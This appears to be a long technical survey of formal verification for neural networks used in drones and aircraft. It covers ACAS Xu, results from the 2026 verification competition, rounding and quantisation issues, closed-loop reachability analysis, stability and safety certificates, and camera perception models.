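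The theorem does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. The competition contains 100 networks built from logical formulas in much the same way, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools gave the right answer for every one. Worst-case hardness also does not explain why learned software is harder to verify than ordinary software. Ordinary software is worse by that standard, since no algorithm can decide every question about every program. People have nevertheless proved the seL4 kernel correct, because they wrote it in parts with known purposes and could supply the invariants that a proof needs. A trained network has no such parts, so the verifier has to search.

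### ACAS Xu

Researchers have most often verified a family of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, built as an early prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The five inputs describe the motion and relative position of the aircraft and an intruder. The five outputs are scores, and the lowest one determines whether the system reports "clear of conflict" or advises a turn. Because the inputs are physical quantities, not pixels, people can write requirements for the networks. For example, a network must report "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and must never report it if the intruder is close and on a collision course.

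Before 2017, specialised tools could handle networks with only about 10 to 20 hidden units. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that general-purpose solvers struggle because they treat every ReLU as a choice between two alternatives and may end up solving a separate linear problem for each combination. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, postpones these choices. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and first finds values that satisfy all the linear conditions, even if some pairs don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then repairs these pairs one at a time.

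To search for an input that makes g at least 0.6, Reluplex might start with x = 0 and a first unit that outputs 0.6. These values are inconsistent, so the solver could raise x to 0.6. The second unit should then output 0.1 instead of 0, which lowers g to 0.5. The solver may try several such repairs, and if they keep failing, it splits a unit into its two cases. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) therefore describes Reluplex as a form of branch and bound that does not rank sub-problems by how promising they are. On the ACAS Xu networks, many ReLUs never needed a split, and the Reluplex team proved several of the requirements.

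Some of the original proofs took days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, each tool had a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Three tools settled all 186 problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems.

Much of this success is due to the small number of inputs. In principle, 300 units can be active or inactive in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But if all 300 were in one layer, five inputs could produce at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ of them. The ACAS Xu networks have six layers, which allows more combinations, but having few inputs still limits the search, and the verifier can also split the input ranges directly. These proofs cover one answer of the network at a time. They do not show that the aircraft stays safe over a whole encounter, which the next section discusses.

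### Image networks in 2026

Results for image networks are much more mixed. The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the overall winner of the 2026 competition, performed on several problem sets.

| Problem set | Input values | Weights and constants | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
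| TinyImageNet images | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets, the designers removed images on which a simple bounding pass could prove robustness, to leave the harder ones. The counts are therefore not estimates of how robust the networks are.

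The image classifier VGG16 is by far the largest network here, yet α,β-CROWN proved all of its properties. There are only 18, and they range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. When only one pixel can vary, most units' inputs barely change, so those units never switch between active and inactive and the verifier has little to search. Fifteen of the proofs took less than half a minute each. The other three took more than 17 minutes each, and no other tool proved all three.

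The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, with only two or three layers, and they label about 60% of images correctly. A change of one brightness level per value was still enough to leave 77 of 200 problems unsettled after 100 seconds each. Transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the image, and straight lines bound a product badly. If p and q each lie between −1 and 1, the two standard upper bounds on pq are

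1 + p − q and 1 − p + q.

At p = q = 0, both bounds are 1, but the product is 0. Such errors accumulate across layers. Splitting a ReLU into its two cases makes it exactly linear in each, but a product stays curved however finely its input range is split.

The simplified YOLO detector from the previous section replaces the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network, and each 52 × 52 input image has only 8,112 colour values. A drone camera with a million pixels produces about three million colour values per frame, about 370 times as many. Drones usually shrink the frame before analysing it, but a girder or a wire soon disappears when the image is only 52 pixels across.

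The Collins Aerospace network is the nearest match to a drone's camera in input size. Its 1.2 million input values correspond to a colour image of roughly 640 × 640 pixels. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties, so the network is not robust in those six cases. These results don't show whether a verifier could have proved the properties if they had held. A tool can refute a property with a single image that violates it, so refutation remains possible at sizes where a proof may be infeasible.

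Across the whole main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. This figure overstates its general performance, because the main track contains only problem sets that at least half of the participating teams voted for, and the teams choose their own settings.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems and scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, which wrote the code. The same laboratory also entered nnenum, a verifier it has developed over several years, which came eleventh with 489 points. Vibecheck combines mostly known techniques, so its result is stronger evidence that AI can now build a good verifier quickly than that verifiers can avoid the exponential worst case.

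### Training a network to be provable

Engineers can also make the search easier by training the network differently. Certified training reduces the error on each example image, as ordinary training does, but it also reduces the worst error that interval bounds allow for any permitted change to that image. This pushes the weights towards values that give tight bounds and few undecided units. The networks in the earlier table of provably robust classifiers were trained this way.

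Verification takes a lot of computing time even for these networks. Ladner and colleagues report that, across six of them, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, or about 5%. At 1,000 seconds each, those unsuccessful attempts alone would take almost 35 days if run one after another.

The unanswered problems can be numerous enough to change a comparison. Two of the six networks use the same basic design for CIFAR-10 and the same radius of two brightness levels, but one is wider:

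| Network | Correct on the unchanged image | Correct and proved robust | Out of time | Highest possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |

The last column adds the unanswered problems to the proved ones, as if all of them were robust. The standard network is more robust by almost six percentage points if only the proofs are counted. But the wider network could be ahead if most of the unanswered problems are robust. An engineer choosing between them can't tell whether the wider network is less robust or only harder to verify.

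Stronger training avoids most of these timeouts. For the two networks trained at a radius of eight levels, only about 1.3% of the problems timed out, but training at that radius greatly reduces accuracy, as the earlier table showed.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

The proof about g used exact arithmetic, and many verification algorithms assume the same. A drone's processor rounds its results. The common 32-bit number format keeps about seven significant digits, and around ten million it can represent only whole numbers. Consider a network that adds a large constant and removes it again:

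ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 10,000,000) − 10,000,000.

In exact arithmetic this equals g, so the proof that the output never exceeds 0.6 still applies. At x = 0.9 the exact output is 0.5. If the processor first adds the constant to 0.9, it rounds 10,000,000.9 to 10,000,001. Subtracting 0.4 gives 10,000,000.6, which it rounds to 10,000,001 again. After removing the constant, it outputs 1, which violates the requirement. If it instead subtracts 0.4 from 0.9 before adding the constant, it gets 10,000,000.5, rounds this to 10,000,000 and outputs 0. The order of the additions therefore changes the network's output, and both outputs are wrong.

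Trained networks seldom contain such constants, but an attacker who supplies a network could include one deliberately. Ordinary rounding errors are tiny, but they matter if a property holds with no room to spare. If the requirement were g ≤ 0.5, an output of 0.5000001 would break it. The usual remedy is to prove a stricter bound, such as g ≤ 0.6 − δ instead of g ≤ 0.6, where δ is larger than the total rounding error on the target hardware for any order of operations. The verifier's own arithmetic also rounds, so it needs the same care. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds remain sound under floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim this for its faster mode on graphics processors.

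Small drones often use quantised networks, which save energy and memory by storing each value as a small integer, but round much more coarsely. Suppose the outputs of both units in g use eight bits, so that the range from 0 to 1 has 256 levels. Each output is then off by at most 0.002, and g stays below 0.504, within the limit of 0.6. With two bits, the only levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. At x = 0.9, the first output rounds up from 0.9 to 1 and the second rounds down from 0.4 to 1/3. The difference is 0.67, which breaks the requirement. A proof about the original network therefore applies to the quantised one only if it includes a bound on the effect of quantisation, which can accumulate over many layers. The alternative is to verify the quantised network itself. The traffic-sign networks with weights of +1 or −1, for which no tool proved any property, are an extreme case of quantisation.

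Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted range. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because a property can hold on the exact range and fail on the slightly larger one. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy the written limits exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result as evidence against a tool that proved the property. This makes the judging repeatable, though another computer might still disagree in the closest cases.

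### How far to trust the verifier

Verifiers are large programs and contain bugs, so the competition checks their answers, mainly by comparing them. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second must supply a counterexample that the organisers can confirm. If it does, the first tool loses 150 points. A tool that reports a violation and cannot support it loses the same amount. This check catches a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample; otherwise the false proof earns ten points, the same as a real one.

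The competition entry SobolBox shows that many unproved results can pass this check. It samples a network's outputs, looks for the extremes and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", meaning they are not proofs. The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proved properties, including 115 for ACAS Xu, and penalised only two of its answers.

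A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, typically in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full marks because nobody had a counterexample. But the designers of this set had already removed most images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. ACT also received ten penalties on other problems. Its 200 results may be correct, but the competition gives no good reason to rely on them.

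The report's error count, headed "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample, includes every main-track answer that drew a penalty. It combines false proofs, invalid counterexamples and violations reported without a counterexample, without a breakdown. Agate, a new tool, has 955 entries, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. NeuralSAT has 94, 86 of them from a single set of text-classification problems. α,β-CROWN has one, on a problem for which no tool has an accepted answer, so it was probably a counterexample that failed the organisers' check. Vibecheck, PyRAT and three others have none. The count alone therefore doesn't show whether a tool is sound.

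Problems with known answers provide a stricter test. Examples are the 100 networks built from logical formulas, 50 of which have a solution and 50 of which do not. SuperSimple received 14 penalties on these networks. The solutions lie exactly on the edge of what the requirement permits, so small rounding errors could hide them. SoundnessBench contains networks in which the designers planted counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary attacks. Of its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN settled 59, Vibecheck settled 53, and NeuralSAT settled 27 and received eight penalties.

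ACT also tests itself as it runs, by feeding sample inputs through the network and checking that every value falls within the bounds it has computed. If a verifier computed an upper bound of 0.4 for g, evaluating g at x = 0.7 would give 0.5 and expose the error. Passing the check doesn't prove that the bounds are correct, because it covers only the sampled inputs.

The most reliable solution would be for verifiers to write out their proofs so that a much simpler program could check them. For g, the proof would take a few lines: cut at x = 0; on the left, both units are zero; on the right, the slope α = 1 gives 0.5. The checker would only have to confirm that the pieces cover the whole range and that the arithmetic is right. Because it would not have to search, its code would be short enough for engineers to examine closely or verify in a system such as Coq. The proof could be very large for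 a network that needed millions of cuts. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal, but the competition does not yet require them.

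## Proofs about a network that flies the drone from known state

A network that controls a drone produces a new output many times a second, and each output changes the state the network receives next, so a proof has to cover the whole closed loop. Such a proof is easiest for small networks that take the state as input, because there is no camera to model. Most methods for these controllers assume the network always receives the drone's true state.

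### Following the drone step by step

Reachability analysis, the most common method, begins with a set of starting states, such as every height between 0.9 and 1.1 metres combined with every climbing speed up to 0.2 metres per second. From this set, a tool computes every state the drone could be in after one control step, then after two, and so on. Together, these states form the reachable set. Tools can rarely compute it exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If the over-approximation never overlaps the unsafe states, the drone is safe for as many steps as the tool has covered. An overlap is inconclusive, because it may consist entirely of unreachable states.

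Impossible states do more damage here than in the analysis of a single output, because every step starts from the result of the one before. Let x be the drone's height error in metres, and suppose the controller corrects half of the error at each step:

x′ = x + u, with u = −0.5x.

A network with two ReLUs can compute this controller exactly, as u = 0.5 · ReLU(−x) − 0.5 · ReLU(x). Substituting u gives x′ = 0.5x, so an error between −1 and 1 shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step.

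Suppose a tool analyses the network and the motion separately. A verifier finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which is exactly right. The tool then adds this range to the range of x and gets −1.5 to 1.5. The upper end combines x = 1 with u = 0.5, which describes a drone that is a metre too high and climbs further. The network would never do this, but the tool has not kept track of which action belongs to which state. The next step starts from the wider range, so the bound grows by half again.

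| Control steps | True largest error (metres) | Bound from separate ranges (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 58 |

The tool lost information when it added the two ranges. The range of u was already exact, so a better network verifier would not help.

### Keeping the state and the action linked

The remedy is to bound the action by a formula in x instead of by two numbers. The straight-line bounds from the previous section do this. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2, and ReLU(x) is at least x. Therefore

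u ≤ 0.25(1 − x) − 0.5x = 0.25 − 0.75x,

x′ = x + u ≤ 0.25 + 0.25x ≤ 0.5.

By symmetry, x′ is at least −0.5, so the bound is exact. The same calculation halves the range at every later step, and after ten steps the bound is 0.001 metres instead of 58.

With several state variables, a tool can also lose information about how they depend on each other. Suppose two variables trade off as a pendulum's position and speed do, so that the set of possible states turns by 45 degrees at every step. If the tool stores each set as an upright box, it has to draw a new box around the turned one, √2 times as wide. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as it was at the beginning.

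Tools therefore use more flexible descriptions. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, shapes that can turn and have curved edges. Others use Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small range for the error, so quantities that depend on the same starting state stay linked. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) divides such tools by how they treat the network. POLAR (2021) expresses the network in the same mathematical form as the motion, so a single calculation covers both. CROWN-Reach analyses the network separately with the straight-line bounds of α,β-CROWN, then combines them with a Taylor model of the motion. This scales better to large networks, but the tool has to convert between the two forms at every step.

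### A quadrotor with twelve state variables

The best-known drone problem for these tools is QUAD, part of the ARCH-COMP comparison. Its twelve state variables are the quadrotor's position, velocity, tilt and heading angles, and rates of rotation. A network with three hidden layers of 64 units takes these as input every 0.1 seconds and sets the thrust and two turning forces. Each position coordinate can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4 metres, and each velocity component anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4 metres per second. The network must bring the quadrotor to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and hold it there until the 5-second period ends.

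*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for three tools on this problem. CORA proved the requirement in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also proved it, but had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach was not precise enough to prove it, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. It succeeded only when the starting values were restricted to between −0.004 and 0.004, which is a hundredth of the original width in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume.

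Tools can thus prove a useful property of a network that flies a realistic model of a quadrotor, which contradicts the blanket claim that formal verification fails on learned control. However, the property limits only the height, so a quadrotor that drifts sideways into a wall at a height of one metre would still satisfy it. The proof also assumes that the tilt and rotation rates start at exactly zero and that there is no wind.

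The proof also covers only 50 control decisions. In the CartPole problem, a network balances a pole on a moving cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, and a proof has to cover 500 decisions. CORA completed that proof only after the starting range of every variable was reduced to 40% of its width. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make the over-approximations grow. A drone that corrects its attitude 500 times a second would make 2,500 decisions in the five seconds that QUAD covers.

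Training can make these proofs easier, as it does for image networks. In one navigation problem, two controllers steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other on whole sets of states instead of single points. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to prove the first controller correct and 2.3 seconds to prove the second. Another tool, JuliaReach, could prove only the second controller correct.

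The set of solved problems in the benchmark barely changed between 2025 and 2026, and none of its controllers has more than a thousand neurons. One spacecraft-docking problem has simple motion and a small network, but no tool has solved it yet. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the problem's speed limit, which is curved because it depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

### The same controller in three models

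A closed-loop proof also depends on how the model treats time, even when the network is the same. In another ARCH-COMP problem, a network has to swing a leaning pendulum towards the upright position within half a second. Three tools proved that it succeeds if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds that command between updates. A fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that responds continuously, and in that model a simulated run misses the target. Akinwande and colleagues found a violation in a third model, which calculates the pendulum's motion in steps of 0.05 seconds.

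The jumps come from Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. If a quantity oscillates at ω radians per second, each step of δ seconds multiplies its amplitude by √(1 + ω²δ²). With ω = 5 and δ = 0.1, a steady oscillation grows by 12% at every step. The approximation can therefore make a stable system look unstable, and a fault between two steps may also go unnoticed.

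In this step-by-step form, QUAD remains unsolved. Akinwande and colleagues tried four tools on it, including CORA, and all four were inconclusive, even though the height only had to enter the target range at some point, not stay there. This does not contradict the ARCH-COMP proof, which used a different model of the drone's motion. An engineer who wants to rely on either model has to know which is closer to the real drone and its flight computer.

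### Working from both ends

One way to limit the growth of over-approximations is to take fewer steps in a row. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, calculate forwards from the starting states for most of the period and backwards from the goal or the unsafe states for the rest. The proof succeeds if, where the two calculations meet, all the forward states are among those that lead to the goal, or none are among those that can lead to an unsafe state.

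When the backward calculation approximates the set of states that reach the goal, it may leave out good states but must not include bad ones. In the height controller example, where x′ = 0.5x, if the goal is an error of at most 0.1 metres, all errors up to 0.2 metres reach it in one step. If the tool finds only those up to 0.15, it misses some good states, but everything it proves is still true. If it included errors up to 0.3, it would accept 0.25, which leads to 0.125 and misses the goal. For unsafe states, the tool must instead include every state that might lead to one.

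The researchers tested three problems, each with networks of three sizes. The table shows the time for the largest networks. Forward analysis checks in one run that the system reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. FABRIC needs a separate run for each check, so the last column adds the times of its two runs.

| Problem | State variables | Forward analysis only | FABRIC, both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
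| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Simple car (unicycle model) | 4 | 49 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 2.0 hours | 4.1 hours |

FABRIC helped considerably with the car, where the forward analysis had to follow 50 steps. On the attitude problem, which is the closest of the three to a drone, the combined method took twice as long over only ten steps. The researchers did not test the combined method on QUAD.

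*Closing the Loop* presents CLIPPER, an algorithm that writes out all the steps of a flight as one long calculation in which copies of the network alternate with the equations of motion. CLIPPER then applies branch and bound to the whole calculation. It can split the range of a state variable in the middle of the flight as well as at the start, or split a unit inside the network. On the 12 step-by-step problems that Akinwande and colleagues tested, CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that hold and computed reachable sets for the four that do not. CORA produced results for eight of the 12 problems. For the simple car, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while two older methods that also treat the loop as a single problem took 66 minutes and 4.5 hours. CORA took 13 seconds, probably because CLIPPER stores its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which fit poorly when the car turns.

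For small controllers like these, the physics is harder to analyse than the network. While solving these problems, CLIPPER never split a unit of the network, because most of the imprecision came from the equations of motion and splitting the state variables always had a greater expected improvement. The car's controller has 500 ReLUs, and only seven of them were ever undecided in a first pass over the whole drive.

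### A glider with eleven neurons

The clearest example is *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025), which studies a drone much simpler than a quadrotor. The drone is a glider a few centimetres across, based on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. Swarms of such gliders could drift on the wind and measure weather or pollution. The glider has no motor and steers by shifting its centre of mass, which makes it pitch up or down. The paper's model of the glider is two-dimensional and has six state variables.

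The controller has three hidden layers of only 6, 4 and 1 neurons. The team trained it to imitate a conventional controller that follows a straight line sloping down at 45 degrees. Ideally, they would have proved that from any starting state, the glider eventually comes within a distance y* of this line and stays there for as long as it flies, but no available tool could handle this. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, checks networks but not equations of motion, and CORA follows the motion but only for a limited time, so the team divided the problem between the two.

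Kessler and colleagues used Marabou to check the network alone. One requirement was that the network must make the glider pitch down whenever it is more than y* above the line. The original network met this requirement only when y* was at least 46 units. Training on deliberately difficult examples reduced that distance to 30 units, and training on the requirement itself reduced it to 27. The matching requirement for a glider below the line held only from 42 units, however the network was trained. For comparison, the horizontal positions in the training data span about 41 units. The researchers call the guaranteed region too wide to be useful. A further requirement, that the network should make only moderate commands when the glider is close to the line at a moderate pitch, failed for every distance.

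A plausible cause of these results is that the requirements cover every combination of speed, pitch and position within the limits of the training data. Many of those combinations would never occur in flight, and the network had no examples of them to learn from. Marabou cannot exclude them because it has no model of how the glider moves. The amount of computation the search needs is unlikely to be the cause, since the network has only eleven ReLUs.

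CORA does have such a model, but the software could not handle the full aerodynamic equations. Lift and drag depend on the angle of the airflow through a long chain of nonlinear formulas, whose derivatives grew too large. After the team simplified the equations, the reachable set still tended to grow uncontrollably within relatively few steps. They had to split the starting set into pieces and advance the calculation by only 0.01 seconds at a time, and some runs took more than eight hours.

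CORA eventually proved that one of the networks, trained on difficult examples, brings the glider to within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds. It could not prove this for the original network. The proof covers starting heights from 1.43 to 4.29 units but only one value for each of the other five variables, so the glider must start at exactly the assumed speed and pitch, without rotating. When several variables were given starting ranges, the set exploded again.

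QUAD's controller has 192 hidden neurons, and CORA analyzed it in 33 seconds. The glider's controller has only 11, but analyzing it took hours, even for a much smaller set of starting states. Network size is therefore a poor guide to whether engineers can verify a drone. The glider model also omitted turbulence, which would affect a glider this light more than almost anything else.

### Good answers and an unsafe encounter

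The ACAS Xu proofs in the previous section cover single advisories, but a safe encounter requires a series of them, each given early enough for the aircraft to respond. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed the whole encounter by working backwards from collisions. Even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that follow the advice at once, and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the networks' advice leads to a collision. Proofs of selected properties of the same networks had not ruled out these collisions.

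ARCH-COMP contains a smaller problem of this kind, based on VerticalCAS, a related system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. It uses nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The aircraft is descending, with an intruder 129 to 133 feet below it and 25 seconds away horizontally. After each of the first ten seconds, the vertical distance must be more than 100 feet. Each advisory permits a few different accelerations, so the tools analyse a pilot who always chooses the middle one and a pilot who always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on every case:

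| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

No advice from the networks could have prevented the violations at the two highest speeds. The strongest permitted response is an upward acceleration of a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. If an aircraft 129 feet above the intruder is descending at 25.5 feet per second and responds this way at once, it is only 99.5 feet away after two seconds, which is too close to meet the requirement. The violations are not collisions, because the aircraft are still 15 seconds apart horizontally after ten seconds.

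At 22.5 feet per second, the requirement holds for one pilot and fails for the other, even though the networks and starting positions are the same. No analysis of the networks alone could distinguish the two cases, because the difference arises after the networks give their advice.

### Certificates for unlimited time

All the reachability proofs so far cover only a fixed period, such as 5 seconds for QUAD or 20 seconds for the glider. A certificate function can remove this limit. It is a function of the state, and proving how it behaves over a single step establishes stability or safety for all later steps.

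A Lyapunov function V establishes stability, and works like a measure of how far the drone still is from its target. Let F(x) be the state one step after x, including the effect of the controller. For a target state x*, Li and colleagues give these conditions:

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x,

V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x except x*.

For the height controller, F(x) = 0.5x, and the function V(x) = x² satisfies both conditions because its value falls to a quarter of the previous value at each step. This argument holds for any number of steps, so there is no need to compute the reachable states one step at a time.

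In practice, the verifier checks these conditions only within some region, and the drone might leave it. Suppose V(x, y) = x² + 4y², and the verifier has checked the box where x and y both lie between −1 and 1. A step from (0, 1) to (1.5, 0) lowers V from 4 to 2.25, as required, but takes the drone outside the box, where the conditions haven't been checked. The usual solution is to limit the guarantee to starting states with V ≤ c, where c is small enough that all such states lie inside the box. Here c = 1 works. A drone that starts with V ≤ 1 can never leave this smaller region, because V would have to rise.

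Another difficulty arises at the target itself, where V no longer falls. Close to it, the decrease is so small that a verifier cannot distinguish it from zero. In their example program, Li and colleagues therefore ask the verifier to prove a slightly different condition:

V(F(x)) < 0.9 · V(x) + 0.000001.

Under this condition, V shrinks by about a tenth per step while it is large, but over many steps it is only guaranteed to approach 0.00001 or less. With V = x², the height error ends up within about 3 millimetres of zero. That is good enough for most drones, but it no longer guarantees that the drone converges to the exact target.

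A barrier function B establishes safety. It must satisfy three conditions:

B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state,

B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state,

B(x) ≥ 0 ⟹ B(F(x)) ≥ 0.

By induction, B never becomes negative, so the drone is never in an unsafe state at a control step. Safety between steps needs a separate argument. The earlier invariant for the 120-metre height limit is a barrier function, with B = H − h − v²/(2b). A barrier function does not ensure that the drone reaches its destination. For example, a drone that hovers at 50 metres until its battery runs out satisfies the height limit.

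To check either kind of certificate, a verifier has to prove an inequality about one step. α,β-CROWN can treat the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate as a single calculation and bound its result. Since the calculation covers only one step, over-approximations do not accumulate over the flight. But the verifier has to cover the whole region in which the guarantee should apply, not only a small starting set. If the range of each variable is split into ten parts, a model with twelve state variables could need a trillion boxes, so the number of variables remains a serious limit.

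### Training a controller with its certificate

Finding a certificate is usually the harder task. Engineers can sometimes derive one from the physics, as with the height limit, but a trained controller rarely follows a formula they could use. Akinwande and colleagues consider this difficulty the main drawback of the approach. To address it, engineers often train the controller and the certificate together and use a verifier to correct them.

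A very small version shows how this works. Let the controller be u = −kx, where training sets the number k, and keep V(x) = x² fixed. The next state is (1 − k)x. Suppose training on a few examples has produced k = 2.5. The verifier looks for a state in which V does not fall and returns x = 1, where the controller overshoots to −1.5 and V rises from 1 to 2.25. This counterexample joins the training data, with a penalty equal to the rise in V:

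(1 − k)² − 1 = 1.25.

The penalty rises at a rate of 2(k − 1) = 3 as k increases, so training lowers k. With a step size of 0.2, the new k is 2.5 − 0.2 · 3 = 1.9. The controller now moves x to −0.9x, which multiplies V by 0.81. The verifier finds no further counterexample and proves that V falls for every x other than zero.

In practice, the controller has hundreds or thousands of weights, and V may be a network too. Researchers call the procedure counterexample-guided synthesis. Li and colleagues also describe certified training, as in the previous section, but with boxes of states instead of altered images. This is possible because the bounds change smoothly with the weights, so training can improve them directly.

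The guarantee depends only on the final proof, so unreliable training does not weaken it. However, the procedure may never finish, because each correction can create a violation elsewhere. Failure to find a certificate does not show that the controller is unstable. Training may also succeed only for a small region around the target, and a gust that pushes the drone outside that region leaves it with no guarantee.

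### Certificates for a quadrotor

Quadrotor certificates are now used to test general network verifiers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a set of stability problems for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, which reduces the number of state variables from twelve to six. The controller is a shallow ReLU network and V is a quadratic function. The calculation that the tools have to bound includes the equations of motion with their nonlinear terms, which verifiers that accept only ReLUs and additions cannot handle.

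In one of the two models, the controller receives the full state, while in the other it receives only some measurements and a second small network estimates the rest of the state. The proof for the second model must also cover the estimator, so it includes the estimation errors in the quantity that must decrease. This relaxes the assumption of a known state, though the measurements are still a few numbers rather than an image.

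Solving every problem in this set would not prove the quadrotor stable, because each problem covers only a randomly chosen part of the region of interest and a full proof would have to cover the whole region. The designers adjusted the size of these parts to make the problems suitably difficult within the time limit.

Engineers can also replace the equations of motion with a network trained on flight data. Li and colleagues use such a model in their first example, where the next state is the current one plus a small correction computed by a network. This is convenient because the verifier only has to handle operations it already supports, and it may be the only option for a drone whose aerodynamics nobody can write down. But the proof then applies to the learned model, and engineers have to account for how it differs from the real drone.

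Suppose a learned model predicts x′ = 0.5x for the height error, while the real drone may differ from the prediction by up to 0.05 metres at each step. With V = x², a decrease is certain only if

0.5|x| + 0.05 < |x|,

which means |x| > 0.1. The proof for the learned model promised convergence to zero, but the real drone is only guaranteed to come within about 10 centimetres of its target height. The figure of 0.05 metres also needs a justification. If it is merely the largest error in a set of test flights, the real drone could exceed it on the next one, and then even the 10-centimetre guarantee no longer follows. Physical equations do not avoid this problem entirely, since they leave out gusts, worn propellers and a shifting payload, but engineers can at least examine each term and estimate what is missing.

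## Proofs that include the camera

Suppose the height controller from the previous section reads its height from camera images instead of receiving the true value. A reachability tool has computed that the drone is between 10.0 and 10.2 metres up, and must next compute the controller's possible actions. These depend on the images, so the tool needs a description of the images the camera could produce at those heights. Without this, it would have to allow every image, the network could output almost any height, and the proof would fail at the first step.

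A closed-loop proof therefore needs a map from the drone's state and surroundings to an image. With s for the state and w for the surroundings, such as the light, the weather and the objects in view, one cycle is

image = P(s, w)

estimate = N(image)

action = C(estimate)

next state = F(s, action).

The tools in the previous section can handle the controller C and the motion F, and the perception network N is at least a known calculation. But nobody can write down the camera P for a real scene, because it would have to include the shape and surface of everything in view and the path of the light. Researchers replace P with a simpler model of the camera and the scene, called a perception surrogate. The four steps then combine into one function from each state to the next, which a verifier can analyse. The resulting proof applies to the real drone only to the extent that the surrogate is accurate.

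### A runway made of two lines

If a scene is simple enough, geometry gives P exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, modelled an aircraft on its landing approach. Its camera sees nothing but the two sides of the runway, drawn as straight lines in an image of 16 × 16 pixels, and each pixel is either on or off. In an ideal pinhole camera, a point X metres to one side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance of

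f · X/Z

from the centre of the image, where f depends on the lens. A ReLU network cannot compute this division exactly, because its output consists of straight pieces. The researchers avoid the problem by describing the aircraft's position differently. Instead of metres, they use the points where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image. These points determine the position completely, and the verifier no longer has to divide.

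The remaining task is to switch on the pixels that a line crosses. A line crosses the edge of a pixel if its two ends lie on opposite sides of that edge, and the two ends of the edge lie on opposite sides of the line. Each condition compares the signs of two numbers. Two non-zero numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when

|a + b| = |a| + |b|,

and since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), ReLUs can carry out the whole test. It takes 68 of them per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 in total. Nobody trains this network, because the geometry fixes every weight.

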